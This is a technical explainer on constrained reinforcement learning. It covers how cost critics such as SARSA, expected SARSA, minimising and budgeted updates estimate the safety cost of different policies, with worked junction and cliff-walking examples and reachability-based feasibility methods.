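# Safety cost estimates and the policy actually executed in constrained reinforcement learning

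## Cost budgets and the policies involved

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected safety cost under a fixed budget. The cost may count collisions, time spent above a speed limit, or units lost in a simulated battle. Researchers apply the framework to robots, vehicles and engines, where safety needs its own limit instead of being combined with reward in one overall score. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the expected safety cost depends on which policy the agent follows. A project usually involves several policies, so a cost estimate that is accurate for one may be wrong for the one the agent finally executes.

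A policy that meets its limit during training, when it adds random noise to its actions, may not meet it when run without noise. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) trains controllers for a heavy-duty hybrid truck powertrain, which must end each trip with the battery within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. One baseline is PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained algorithm. During its training, more than 99.7% of noisy trips on a highway driving cycle met the requirement. The trained controllers were then run without noise at 32 settings of the trade-off between fuel, wear and emissions. In two of ten training runs, 26 and 30 of the 32 settings left the battery 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points below the permitted band. The limit here applies to the final charge, not to a running total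 of cost. The 32 settings also include extreme trade-offs that training almost never drew, so the removal of noise may not explain the whole gap.

Rownak and colleagues also derive how far apart the two can be. Let ξ_det be the distance outside the band without noise and ξ_avg the average distance with it. Then

ξ_det ≤ ξ_avg + ½ · C · v,

where v is the variance of the noise summed over all steps of the trip, and C bounds the curvature of the relation between actions and final charge. If that relation is a straight line, C is zero and the noise-free run does no worse than the noisy average. On a curve, noise shifts the average outcome, and the average outcome is what training has tuned. The trips ran to between 2,947 and 8,156 steps, so v has many terms. The bound limits the possible gap without predicting its actual size.

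It is therefore important to know which policy a cost number describes, more so than for a reward number. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in estimated reward are harmless as long as they preserve the ranking of actions, whereas underestimating cost can produce an unsafe policy.

### The constrained decision process

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step t the environment is in a state s_t, and the policy π picks an action a_t with probability π(a_t | s_t). The environment returns a reward r_t and a non-negative cost c_t, then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks whatever happens t steps ahead by γ^t. Each policy then has an expected return and an expected cost:

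J_R(π) = E_π[ Σ γ^t r_t ]  and  J_C(π) = E_π[ Σ γ^t c_t ].

The symbol E_π stands for the average over episodes in which π chooses every action. With a cost budget d, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Because J_C is an average, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still have episodes with very high cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget.

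*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) requires the budget to be on the same scale as J_C, and adds that many tasks set it as an undiscounted total for the episode. Discounted and undiscounted totals are easy to confuse. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and the policy incurs one unit of cost on one step in 40, at random. Its expected undiscounted total is 25, but with γ = 0.99 its expected discounted total is about 2.5. Comparing 2.5 with an undiscounted budget of 25 would suggest a tenfold safety margin, although the policy's expected cost equals the budget. This is a practical risk because the algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested learn from discounted costs but are evaluated in the benchmark on undiscounted totals.

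### The cost value and its index

Learning algorithms use two functions to evaluate individual states and actions. V_c^π(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s onwards when π chooses the actions. The cost value Q_c^π(s, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Averaging Q_c^π(s, a) over π's actions in s gives V_c^π(s), and averaging V_c^π over the starting states gives J_C(π).

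The superscript π is easy to omit, but the cost value depends on it. Suppose a car is approaching a junction and its current action, "keep speed", has no immediate cost. A cautious policy brakes at the next step and incurs no cost. A hasty policy drives on and has a 30% chance of a collision at that step, with a cost of 1. With γ = 0.9, the cost value of "keep speed" is 0 under the cautious policy and 0.27 under the hasty one, although the state, action and environment are the same. Under a budget of 0.1, the action is therefore acceptable only if the cautious policy follows it. The common learning rules differ in which policy they assume will follow.

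A policy's cost also depends on which states it visits. The visit distribution records how often a policy reaches each state, with later steps discounted. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines it as (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s | π). J_C(π) is the average one-step cost under this distribution, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). A dataset can therefore contain accurate costs for every action and still have the wrong average for a policy that visits other states more often.

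### How the learner gets its data

An on-policy algorithm runs its current policy and uses those episodes for an update. The behaviour policy, which produced the data, is the same as the target policy, whose cost the algorithm estimates. The average of the recorded costs is therefore a direct estimate of the target policy's cost, but the algorithm must collect new episodes for every update.

Off-policy algorithms need less interaction with the environment because they learn about the target policy from data that other policies produced. They keep past steps in a replay buffer, a large store of states, actions, rewards, costs and next states, and train on random samples from it. In Tetteh and Fleming's own off-policy method, the buffer holds 500,000 steps, and most training runs last a million steps. By the end of such a run, the buffer contains the second half of the run, so the samples come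 from every version of the policy used during that half.

Many algorithms of both kinds have an actor-critic design. The actor is the policy, usually a neural network, and the critics are other networks that estimate future reward and future cost. The cost critic approximates Q_c. Training adjusts the actor's actions to increase estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, where the multiplier λ is an adjustable weight. The actor has no direct access to the true cost. When the cost critic learns from a replay buffer, it has to estimate the current actor's cost from data collected by earlier versions of the actor.

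In offline learning, the learner cannot interact with the environment and has only a fixed dataset. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the behaviour policies that produced the data may be unknown or far from optimal. Training only on safe episodes does not guarantee a safe policy. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) included a baseline that discards every episode above the cost budget and trains a policy to imitate the rest. It stayed within budget on twelve of fifteen tasks, but on one navigation task with a budget of 25, its average cost was about 33. Their own method certifies, with a stated probability, that only a limited share of the selected training episodes are over budget. They state that the certificate applies only to the training set, and they measure the policy's cost separately by running it.

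### Policies that can differ within one project

Stored data may come from a long series of behaviour policies, and even fresh data can lag behind the learner. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, use parallel workers that each play a whole episode with the parameters they last received. By the time an episode's cost arrives, the learner may already have changed the policy. This lag is short, and the measured cost is accurate for the policy the worker used.

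An off-policy agent also often deliberately acts differently from its target policy to explore for better behaviour. Tetteh and Fleming shift the target policy's proposed action slightly towards higher estimated reward and lower estimated cost, using optimistic estimates of both, but only during data collection. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) also shifts the average action during data collection, and it reports separate training and test costs, both subject to the same budget. An on-policy method needs only one figure because its training and test costs coincide.

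A policy's test cost can be a poor guide to the harm done during training. Li and colleagues trained two simulated driving agents that differed in how they explored. In an overtaking scenario, the finished policies collided 97 and 99 times in 2,000 test episodes, but during training the first agent had left the road or collided 3,215 times and the second 1,665 times. The comparison is rough because each agent was trained only once and the first also failed to finish in 887 of its tests.

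Exploration noise is often removed at deployment, as it was for the truck. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) attributes the preference for deterministic policies to demands for reliability, safety and traceability. It also proves that, under certain conditions on the noise and on the shape of the optimisation problem, training with noise and then removing it converges to the best deterministic policy that respects the constraints. If a neural network has only passed a test with noise, its noise-free policy still needs a separate test.

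Engineers may also add an override between the policy and the environment. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) lists shields that replace forbidden actions, safety layers that correct an action using a learned cost model, recovery policies that take over when estimated risk passes a threshold, and masks that remove inadmissible choices. The executed policy is then the learned policy combined with the override. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent begins an episode with its newly learned policy and switches to a conservative fallback policy when a safety criterion requires it. When it switches, both policies contribute to the episode's cost, which need not match the J_C of either.

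Overrides also affect the data. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, advises that the critic learn from the action that reached the environment rather than the one the actor proposed. Otherwise the critic attributes the harmless result of the replacement action to the dangerous proposal. Bista also recommends recording the intervention rate, which is how often the override changes an action. If that rate is high, a good safety record is weak evidence that the learned policy is safe on its own, and the record no longer applies once somebody removes or loosens the override.

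### Measuring the true cost

The direct way to estimate a policy's cost is to run exactly that policy for many episodes and average the total cost per episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing the expected cost exactly would require infinitely many episodes, and uses a finite set of separate evaluation runs instead. The number of runs matters most when costs are rare and large. For the policy that costs 100 in one episode out of ten, a single episode gives either 0 or 100, while the average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 3, which is tolerable against a budget of 25.

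Tetteh and Fleming ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, without action noise and separately from training. On a navigation task with a budget of 25, three well-known algorithms produced policies with mean costs of 47 to 52. Testing without noise is the right choice if the noise-free policies will be deployed.

Running the policy also exposes errors that don't come from confusing one policy with another. One source is the simulated environment. Shmueli and Shperberg trained their agents inside a learned simulator and compared simulated with real cost over windows of 14 steps. The simulator underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two configurations for which they give percentages. The cost function can also be wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports an algorithm that met the limit on a cost function learned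 from preferences while its true cost exceeded the threshold.

Once a cost has been measured, the bias of an estimate can be calculated as the estimate minus the true value. A negative bias is an underestimate, which can make an unsafe policy look safe. Gao and colleagues measured the bias for two established algorithms by averaging discounted costs over 1,000 episodes under the current policy and subtracting the average from the critic's estimates. The estimates were consistently too low. This comparison tests the critic against the policy being trained at that point. A critic that shows no bias in this test could still misestimate the cost of the exploring policy that gathers the data, or of the deployed policy, which has its noise removed and its overrides in place.

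## Which policy's cost each learning rule estimates

Most cost critics learn from single steps instead of whole episodes. After each step, the learning rule moves the current estimate towards a target, which is the cost just observed plus the critic's own estimate of the cost still to come. Computing that estimate requires an action for the next state, and how the rule chooses this action determines which policy's cost the critic learns to estimate. Two critics trained on the same data, even with unlimited time and no noise, can therefore settle on different estimates because their rules use different next actions.

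### Five updates and one junction

The common rules all have the form

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ c + γ N(s′) − Q_c(s, a) ],

where c is the cost observed after action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and α is a small step size. N(s′) is the estimated cost from the next state onwards, and it is the only term that differs between the rules.

For example, suppose an agent reaches a junction at no cost and chooses between two actions, fast and slow. Fast earns a reward of 10 and, with probability 0.3, incurs a cost of 1. Slow earns a reward of 6 and incurs no cost. The episode then ends. The cost budget is 0.2, and γ is 1. The deployed policy picks fast 80% of the time, while the policy that produced the logged data picked it 20% of the time.

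| Update | N(s′), the cost from the next state onwards | Policy whose cost it converges to | Estimated cost of approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA, on the log | Q_c(s′, a′) for the action a′ taken next in the data | The logged policy | 0.06 |
| Expected SARSA, with the deployed policy | Average of Q_c(s′, a′) over the deployed policy's actions | The deployed policy | 0.24 |
| Minimising | Lowest Q_c(s′, a′) over all actions | The safest policy possible | 0 |
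| Reward-greedy | Q_c(s′, a′) for the action with the highest estimated reward | The policy that maximises reward and ignores cost | 0.30 |
| Worst-case | Highest Q_c(s′, a′) over all actions | The costliest policy possible | 0.30 |

The deployed policy's true cost is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which is over the budget. Expected SARSA estimates this correctly. The minimising update underestimates it by 0.24 and SARSA on the log by 0.18, so both would make the policy appear safe. The other two rules overestimate it by 0.06. Once the agent has reached the junction, all five rules give a cost of 0.3 for fast and 0 for slow, because nothing follows that choice. Their estimates differ one step earlier, when the target has to include a future decision.

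The difference grows in longer tasks. The estimate for s′ came from the same rule, so the rule's assumption about the next action also applies to every later action. The minimising update therefore estimates the cost of an agent that takes the safest action for the rest of the episode. With ten such junctions in a row, the deployed policy's cost would be 2.4, but the minimising estimate would still be 0.

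These results hold when learning is exact, which requires the critic to keep a separate table entry for every pair of state and action. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) gives the other conditions. The data must return to every pair infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The minimising update then converges to Q*, the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. An update that averages over a fixed policy ρ converges to that policy's cost value. A neural network trained for a limited time meets none of these conditions exactly, so its errors add to those in the table.

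### The same log, two answers

SARSA and expected SARSA can give different answers from the same data. Suppose the log holds 1,000 approaches to the junction. The logged policy went fast in about 200 of them, and about 60 of those incurred a cost. SARSA uses whichever action came next in each episode, so it spreads 60 units of cost over 1,000 approaches and arrives at 0.06. Expected SARSA first works out what each action costs, which for fast is 60/200 = 0.3, and then weights the actions by the probabilities of a policy that the engineer supplies:

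N(s′) = Σ π(a′ | s′) Q_c(s′, a′).

The result is 0.24 with the deployed policy's probabilities, but would be 0.06 again with the logged policy's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that expected SARSA can be on-policy or off-policy, depending on which policy is used in the expectation. Expected SARSA also has lower variance than SARSA because it averages over the next actions instead of sampling one.

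The correction requires some data on every action that the target policy takes. If the logged policy had never gone fast, the table entry for fast would still hold its arbitrary starting value, and expected SARSA would give that value a weight of 80%.

SARSA is still sound if the data come from the policy of interest. It would also converge to 0.24 if it were run on fresh episodes of the deployed policy. Its estimate reflects everything that influenced the recorded actions, including exploration noise. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that when a policy takes random actions at a fixed rate, SARSA converges to the value of that policy, randomness included. It reaches the optimal values only if the randomness fades to zero while the agent still tries every action infinitely often.

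### Lower bounds, upper bounds and opponents

The minimising and worst-case estimates are wrong for the deployed policy, but they are wrong in known directions. An average can never lie below the smallest of its terms or above the largest. At every update, the minimising target is therefore at most the expected SARSA target for any policy π, and the worst-case target is at least as high. Repeating the updates preserves that order, so after exact learning

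Q_c^min(s, a) ≤ Q_c^π(s, a) ≤ Q_c^max(s, a) for every policy π.

If the worst-case estimate is within budget, every policy is within budget. If the minimising estimate is over budget, no policy can comply. A worst-case estimate over budget shows only that some policy exceeds the budget, and a minimising estimate within budget shows only that some policy complies. At the junction, judging policies by the worst-case estimate of 0.30 would also rule out a policy that goes fast half the time, although that policy costs only 0.15 and earns 8 on average instead of 6.

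*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses the minimising value to determine whether any policy can stay within the remaining budget. The agent may take an action only if the action's minimising value is at most that budget. With 0.2 left, the agent may approach the junction because going slow there costs 0, but it may not then go fast because that costs 0.3. The estimate of 0 is correct because the restriction forces the agent to go slow. Without the restriction, an agent could go fast at the junction, and its cost could be anything up to 0.3.

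The reward-greedy estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the deployed policy's cost. It equals the worst-case estimate here only because the more rewarding action is also the riskier one. If the reward for slow rises from 6 to 11, the reward-greedy estimate falls to 0. The deployed policy still goes fast 80% of the time until training changes it, so its cost remains 0.24. This can happen in actor-critic training when the reward critic's ranking of the actions changes before the actor's policy does.

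A worst-case target can also be an exact estimate, if somebody hostile may really take over. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, consider an attacker who controls the next action with probability κ. They work with rewards, so their attacker picks the action with the lowest return. Written for costs, the term becomes

N(s′) = (1 − κ) Σ π(a′ | s′) Q_c(s′, a′) + κ max Q_c(s′, a′).

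With κ = 0.1 and the deployed policy, the cost of approaching the junction is 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.246. The agent can learn this value without experiencing an attack, but it must know or estimate κ. Setting κ = 1 gives the pure worst-case update, in which the attacker makes every future decision.

### Cliff walking

The textbook cliff-walking exercise is the best-known demonstration that the next action matters. An agent crosses a grid from a start square to a goal, and a cliff lies along the edge between them. Each step has a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent explores by taking a random action with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

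Q-learning, the most widely used rule for rewards, updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best next action, whatever the agent actually does. It learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff, and the agent follows that path but sometimes falls because one step in ten is random. SARSA learns from the steps the agent actually took, including the random ones, so it assigns low values to squares next to the cliff, and the agent settles on a longer route further away. SARSA collects more reward per episode during training, although Q-learning has correctly identified the best path for an agent that never takes random steps.

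A rough calculation shows why the detour is worthwhile. With four possible moves, the chance of a random step over the edge is 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 on each square beside the cliff. Over eight such squares, the chance of falling at least once is about 18%. With a penalty of 100 per fall, the expected loss is about 18 per crossing, while walking one row further from the edge takes only two extra steps.

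Fox and colleagues also ran a version of the task with costs in place of rewards, so Q-learning's update took a minimum instead of a maximum. Each step cost 1 and a fall cost 5, again with ε = 0.1. As before, Q-learning soon had a rough estimate of the lowest achievable cost and walked along the edge, while expected SARSA learned the cost of its own exploring policy and quickly began avoiding the cliff.

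Their own method, G-learning, is off-policy but avoided the cliff even better than expected SARSA. Its target starts out close to an average over uniformly random actions and shifts towards the minimum as data accumulate. Early estimates therefore include the risk of randomly stepping off the cliff, which steers the agent away from it. At the junction, the same schedule would start with an estimate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and end at 0. How cautious an estimate is depends on the policy used in its target, so the label "off-policy" is a poor guide to it.

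Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, compares the values of the same squares under two fixed policies. Under a random policy, squares near the cliff have low values even when they are close to the goal, because the agent often falls off. Under the optimal policy, every square has a high value.

The difference between Q-learning and SARSA shrinks as exploration decreases. Once ε reaches zero, the agent always takes the action it rates best, so SARSA and Q-learning use the same next action in their updates. Klima and colleagues note that SARSA, expected SARSA and Q-learning share the same target in this limit, though they may approach it differently. If engineers plan to turn off exploration at deployment, Q-learning estimates values for the deployed policy, while SARSA estimates them for the training policy.

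A minimising cost critic can remain inaccurate after exploration stops. In cliff walking, the penalty for falling is part of the score that the agent optimises, so without exploration noise the agent takes the action used in the Q-learning target. A constrained agent instead pursues reward while limiting cost. At the junction, the deployed policy goes fast 80% of the time because fast earns more reward. Removing exploration noise does not make it choose the safest action, so the gap of 0.24 remains.

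### Why the max shortcut fails under a budget

For rewards, the learner can use the maximum over next actions without specifying its future policy in advance, because that policy will take the maximizing action. If a second table does the same for costs, with a minimum in place of the maximum, the two tables no longer have to describe the same policy. At the junction, the reward table would give 10, which requires going fast, and the cost table would give 0, which requires going slow, so no policy could achieve both.

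One fix is to choose a single next action and use it to update both the reward and risk tables. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) does this when the cost is the probability of ending in an error state. The algorithm scores each action as ξ times its estimated reward minus its estimated risk, and both tables use the action with the highest score. At ξ = 0 this is the minimising update, and as ξ grows it approaches the reward-greedy one. In between, both tables describe the same policy, which is not guaranteed when the maximum and minimum are taken separately.

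The algorithm starts at ξ = 0 and raises ξ until the risk in some state passes the permitted level. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them error states, and slipped in a wrong direction 21% of the time. The permitted risk was 0.13. The policy with the lowest risk met that limit on all 25 remaining squares and had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value reached 0.46 but exceeded the limit on two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between the two that still met the limit on all 25 squares.

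At the junction, this repair is safe but wasteful. Fast scores higher than slow when 10ξ − 0.3 > 6ξ, that is, when ξ > 0.075. Below that threshold the agent always goes slow and the estimated cost is 0; above it the agent always goes fast and the estimate is 0.30. No value of ξ gives an estimate in between, and 0.30 exceeds the budget of 0.2, so the algorithm must always go slow, which earns a reward of 6 and leaves the whole budget unused.

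The best policy within the budget is a mixture. If the agent goes fast with probability p, its cost is 0.3p, which reaches 0.2 at p = 2/3. Its reward is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 6, or about 8.67. An update that uses one next action can return only 0 or 0.30, so none of the single-action rules can represent this policy's cost of 0.2. Randomising can be optimal in other problems too. The 2011 paper cites a result that with one constraint, a fixed starting state and equal discount factors, some optimal policy is deterministic except in at most one state, where it may choose randomly between two actions. The cost of that random choice is included in the cost value of every state that leads to it.

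The shortcut still works when the constraint is a list of permitted actions for each state. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) takes the maximum over only the permitted actions, both in the update and when the agent acts. In its example, ordinary Q-learning pursues a reward of 3 along a path through an unsafe state. If the designer adds a safety check only when the agent acts, the agent is already on the wrong branch when the check intervenes, and it ends with 1. If the update is restricted too, the learned values exclude the unreachable 3, so the agent takes another route worth 2 from the start. A budget on total cost does not provide such a list, because whether an action is acceptable depends on how much cost the rest of the policy will incur.

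### The budgeted Bellman operator

In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) worked out what must replace the maximum. A Bellman operator turns a table of values into an improved one by looking one step ahead, and the updates above are sampled versions of such operators. In their setting, the agent's state includes its remaining budget β, and with each action the agent also chooses the budget for the next step. The table holds a reward value and a cost value for each combination of state, action and next budget.

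To compute the target, the learner has to solve a small optimisation problem at the next state. It searches over probability distributions ρ on the possible next choices:

maximise Σ ρ(a′) Q_r(s′, a′) subject to Σ ρ(a′) Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ β,

where a′ includes the budget handed on and Q_r is the reward value. If several distributions tie on reward, it takes the one with the lowest cost. The target then uses this one distribution to average both the reward values and the cost values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the equivalent problem has no constraint, its solution is the action with the highest value, and the whole expression collapses to a maximum. With a budget it doesn't collapse, and the learner must solve the nested problem for every next state and every budget.

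There is an efficient way to do this. Plot every available choice as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical one, and draw the upper edge of the smallest convex shape that contains the points. The solution mixes the two neighbouring corners on either side of the budget. If their costs are q₁ and q₂, the riskier one gets the probability

p = (β − q₁) / (q₂ − q₁).

At the junction this is (0.2 − 0) / (0.3 − 0) = 2/3, the mixture found above. With a budget of 0.2, the target for approaching the junction is therefore a reward of 8.67 and a cost of exactly 0.2. Computing these targets was the main bottleneck in Carrara and colleagues' algorithm, because it must find a new convex hull for every sample each time it recalculates the targets.

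Ordinary Q-learning is dependable because the usual Bellman operators are contractions. Applying one to two different tables shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor γ, so repeated application leads to a single answer from any starting point. Carrara and colleagues prove that the budgeted operator is not a contraction in any problem with two or more actions, and that it can magnify differences without limit.

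Suppose instead that the estimated costs at the junction were 0.20 for slow and 0.21 for fast, with a budget of 0.20. The agent could then only go slow, for a reward of 6. If both estimates were 0.01 lower, it could always go fast, raising the reward by 4, to 10.

Their algorithm did settle on a solution in experiments on a spoken dialogue system and a simulated driving task. They conjecture that the operator is a contraction as long as the slope of reward with respect to cost stays below 1/γ − 1. At γ = 0.9 that limit is about 0.11, and the slope at the original junction is 4/0.3, or about 13. Dividing all rewards by 200 would bring this slope under the limit, so the condition depends partly on the choice of units.

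Evaluating a fixed policy is much easier than finding the best one within a budget. Carrara and colleagues show that the operator for a given budgeted policy is a contraction, with that policy's values as its only fixed point. The difficulty lies entirely in the search for the best policy, so an algorithm that only needs to know its current policy's cost can avoid it.

The budget in this framework is still a limit on expected cost. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out that such a limit does not directly express whether each request stays within its allowance.

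### Critics that use the agent's own next action

Algorithms that learn a reward table and a constraint table together can evaluate the policy the agent follows. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) presents Triple-Q, which picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two values. The weight on the constraint grows when the agent has been missing its target. Wei, Liu and Ying call it "critical" to update both tables as SARSA does, using the action taken rather than a maximum. The action that maximizes the weighted sum need not be the best in either table, so taking a separate maximum in each would estimate the values of two policies that the agent is not following.

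They prove that with enough episodes the total constraint violation is zero, both in expectation and with high probability. This total adds up violations and surpluses over all episodes, so cautious episodes can offset unsafe ones. At the junction, an agent of this kind would go fast in some episodes and slow in others as the weight moved up and down. It can meet the budget on average even if no single episode's policy is the two-thirds mixture. The guarantee also requires an enormous number of episodes, more than 10⁴⁵ by their formula for a toy problem with two states, two actions, two steps per episode and a slack of 0.1 in the constraint. The theorem supports the design of the update, but we can infer little from it about any training run of realistic length.

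Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, reach the same choice of update by a more direct argument. Reward is what the agent tries to maximise, so a reward critic can reasonably fill in the best next action. Costs are "passive feedback" from actions that the agent chose for their reward. Nothing in the agent's behaviour picks out the action with the highest cost value, and the same reasoning rules out the lowest. Their cost critic therefore uses expected SARSA with the current actor inside the expectation:

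target = c + γ E[ Q_c(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from the current actor.

If the actor goes fast 80% of the time, this target leads to an estimate of 0.24, which falls to 0.15 if training lowers that share to 50%. Because the actor changes throughout training, the critic's estimate may lag slightly behind at any moment.

Two further design choices move Zhang and Guo's estimates away from the exact value. One is a penalty on the square of the critic's output, which they add to its training loss to avoid overestimating future risk. A penalty with weight w shrinks the best-fitting estimate from its target y to y / (1 + w), and the shrinkage compounds from step to step. With w = 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, the estimate for fast falls from 0.30 to 0.273. The target for approaching the junction is then 0.8 × 0.273 = 0.218, and the estimate shrinks again to 0.198. The critic evaluates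 the right policy, but its estimate is just within the budget of 0.2 even though the policy's exact cost is 0.24.

They also clip the critic's output to between 0 and the budget d before using it to adjust the reward. The adjustment multiplies each reward by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as past cost plus estimated future cost rises to d, and turns negative beyond that point. At the start of an episode, past cost is zero, so the clipped total cannot exceed d and the factor cannot go below 0. An action whose estimated future cost is ten times the budget then gets the same factor, 0, as one that would use up the budget exactly. The factor can turn negative only after the agent has incurred some cost in that episode.

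## When it is correct to assume the safest future behaviour

A minimising estimate is correct if something ensures that the agent acts as safely as possible from the next step on. At the junction, an override that replaces every "fast" with "slow" makes the minimising estimate of 0 exact. Without the override, the deployed policy's cost is 0.24.

A critic that follows the current policy gives a state a high cost whenever that policy handles it badly. Early in training, a driving policy may crash at most junctions, and the critic would then steer it away from junctions altogether, although it only needs to learn to slow down. The minimising value, which assumes the safest future behaviour, does not depend on the current policy, so an engineer can learn it first and train the policy afterwards. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues,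 2024) warns that when the reward critic, the cost critic and the policy all learn from one another, small errors can spread between them and make training unstable.

### Reachability values and feasible sets

The case for minimising is strongest when the limit is absolute and the agent must never break it. Let h(s) measure the violation in state s, with positive values for a violation and zero or negative values for safety. The reachability value is

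V_h*(s) = min over policies π of [ max over times t of h(s_t) ], starting from s_0 = s.

V_h*(s) is the smallest worst violation that any policy can achieve from state s. At least one policy can stay safe from s onwards exactly when V_h*(s) ≤ 0, and the states that meet this condition form the largest feasible set. Each policy π also has its own value V_h^π(s), the worst violation that π would cause, and its own feasible set. The largest feasible set is the union of the feasible sets of all policies.

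Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. Let h be the car's distance past the wall, which is negative while the car is in front of it. At 50 metres from the wall, V_h* is −10, because a car that brakes at once stops 10 metres short. At 30 metres it is +10, so a crash is unavoidable even though the car has not reached the wall yet.

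Now suppose the deployed policy does not brake until 35 metres. The policy's own value at 50 metres is +5, so it will hit the wall. The state is in the largest feasible set but not in this policy's feasible set. V_h* shows that a safe continuation exists, but not whether the deployed policy will take it.

Restricting the policy's actions can close this gap. Let Q_h*(s, a) be the smallest achievable worst violation after taking action a in state s. If the policy only takes actions with Q_h* ≤ 0, each action leads to a state where another such action is available, so the policy never violates the limit. The car may keep its speed for a moment at 50 metres, but it must brake at 40 metres.

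### Learning the feasible set from fixed data

Zheng and colleagues' method, FISOR, learns the reachability value from a fixed dataset. The target for each recorded step is

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }.

The maximum carries the worst violation backwards through the episode instead of adding up costs. In principle, V_h(s′) should be the lowest value over all actions in s′. But some of those actions never occur in the data, so the network's values for them are guesses, and taking the lowest guess could severely underestimate V_h(s′).

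FISOR therefore uses only recorded actions and approximates their minimum value by reversed expectile regression. This method fits V_h(s) to the values of the recorded actions by minimizing squared errors, weighted by τ for actions whose value lies below V_h(s) and by 1 − τ for those above it, with τ between 0.5 and 1. Suppose τ is 0.9 and the data contain two equally common actions with values −1 and +1. Their average is 0, but the regression gives −0.8, which is close to the minimum.

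The result depends on how common the safe action is. If it makes up only 5% of the records for that state, the same calculation gives about +0.36, and the method would err on the side of caution by classifying the state as infeasible although a safe action exists.

Random outcomes can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose an action leads to an unavoidable violation, with a value of +1, one time in five, and otherwise to a safe state with a value of −1. Regression on the targets averages over these outcomes, so with γ close to 1 the learned value is about −0.6 and the action appears feasible despite the 20% chance of a violation.

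Once FISOR has learned the feasible set, it trains the policy with two objectives. Inside the set, the policy maximises reward using only actions with Q_h* ≤ 0. Outside it, where a violation is unavoidable, the policy ignores reward and minimises the violation. In both cases, the policy must stay close to the behaviour policy. The solution is a reweighted version of the behaviour policy, which a diffusion model learns to imitate.

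Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on DSRL, a standard benchmark for offline safe reinforcement learning. They report that it was the only method to meet the safety requirement in every task they evaluated, and that it had the highest returns in most of them. These results come from measuring trained policies, whereas the reachability argument applies only if the learned values are accurate and the trained policy gives no probability to unsafe actions.

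### Whose risk triggers the fallback

Other designs check each action as the agent runs and switch to a fallback policy when the risk is too high. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy for reward and a recovery policy for safety. The recovery policy acts instead of the task policy when the risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold. A critic estimates this risk as the discounted probability of a future violation under the combined policy, which includes the switching between the two. The critic's policy-evaluation update uses the combined policy's next action. The critic trains first on offline examples of violations, then on data collected by the combined policy.

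The critic in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following the fallback for the rest of the episode. The task policy's later behaviour doesn't affect this estimate. The method covers both single unsafe states and rules about sequences of events, such as a rule that a submarine may surface only with a rescued diver on board.

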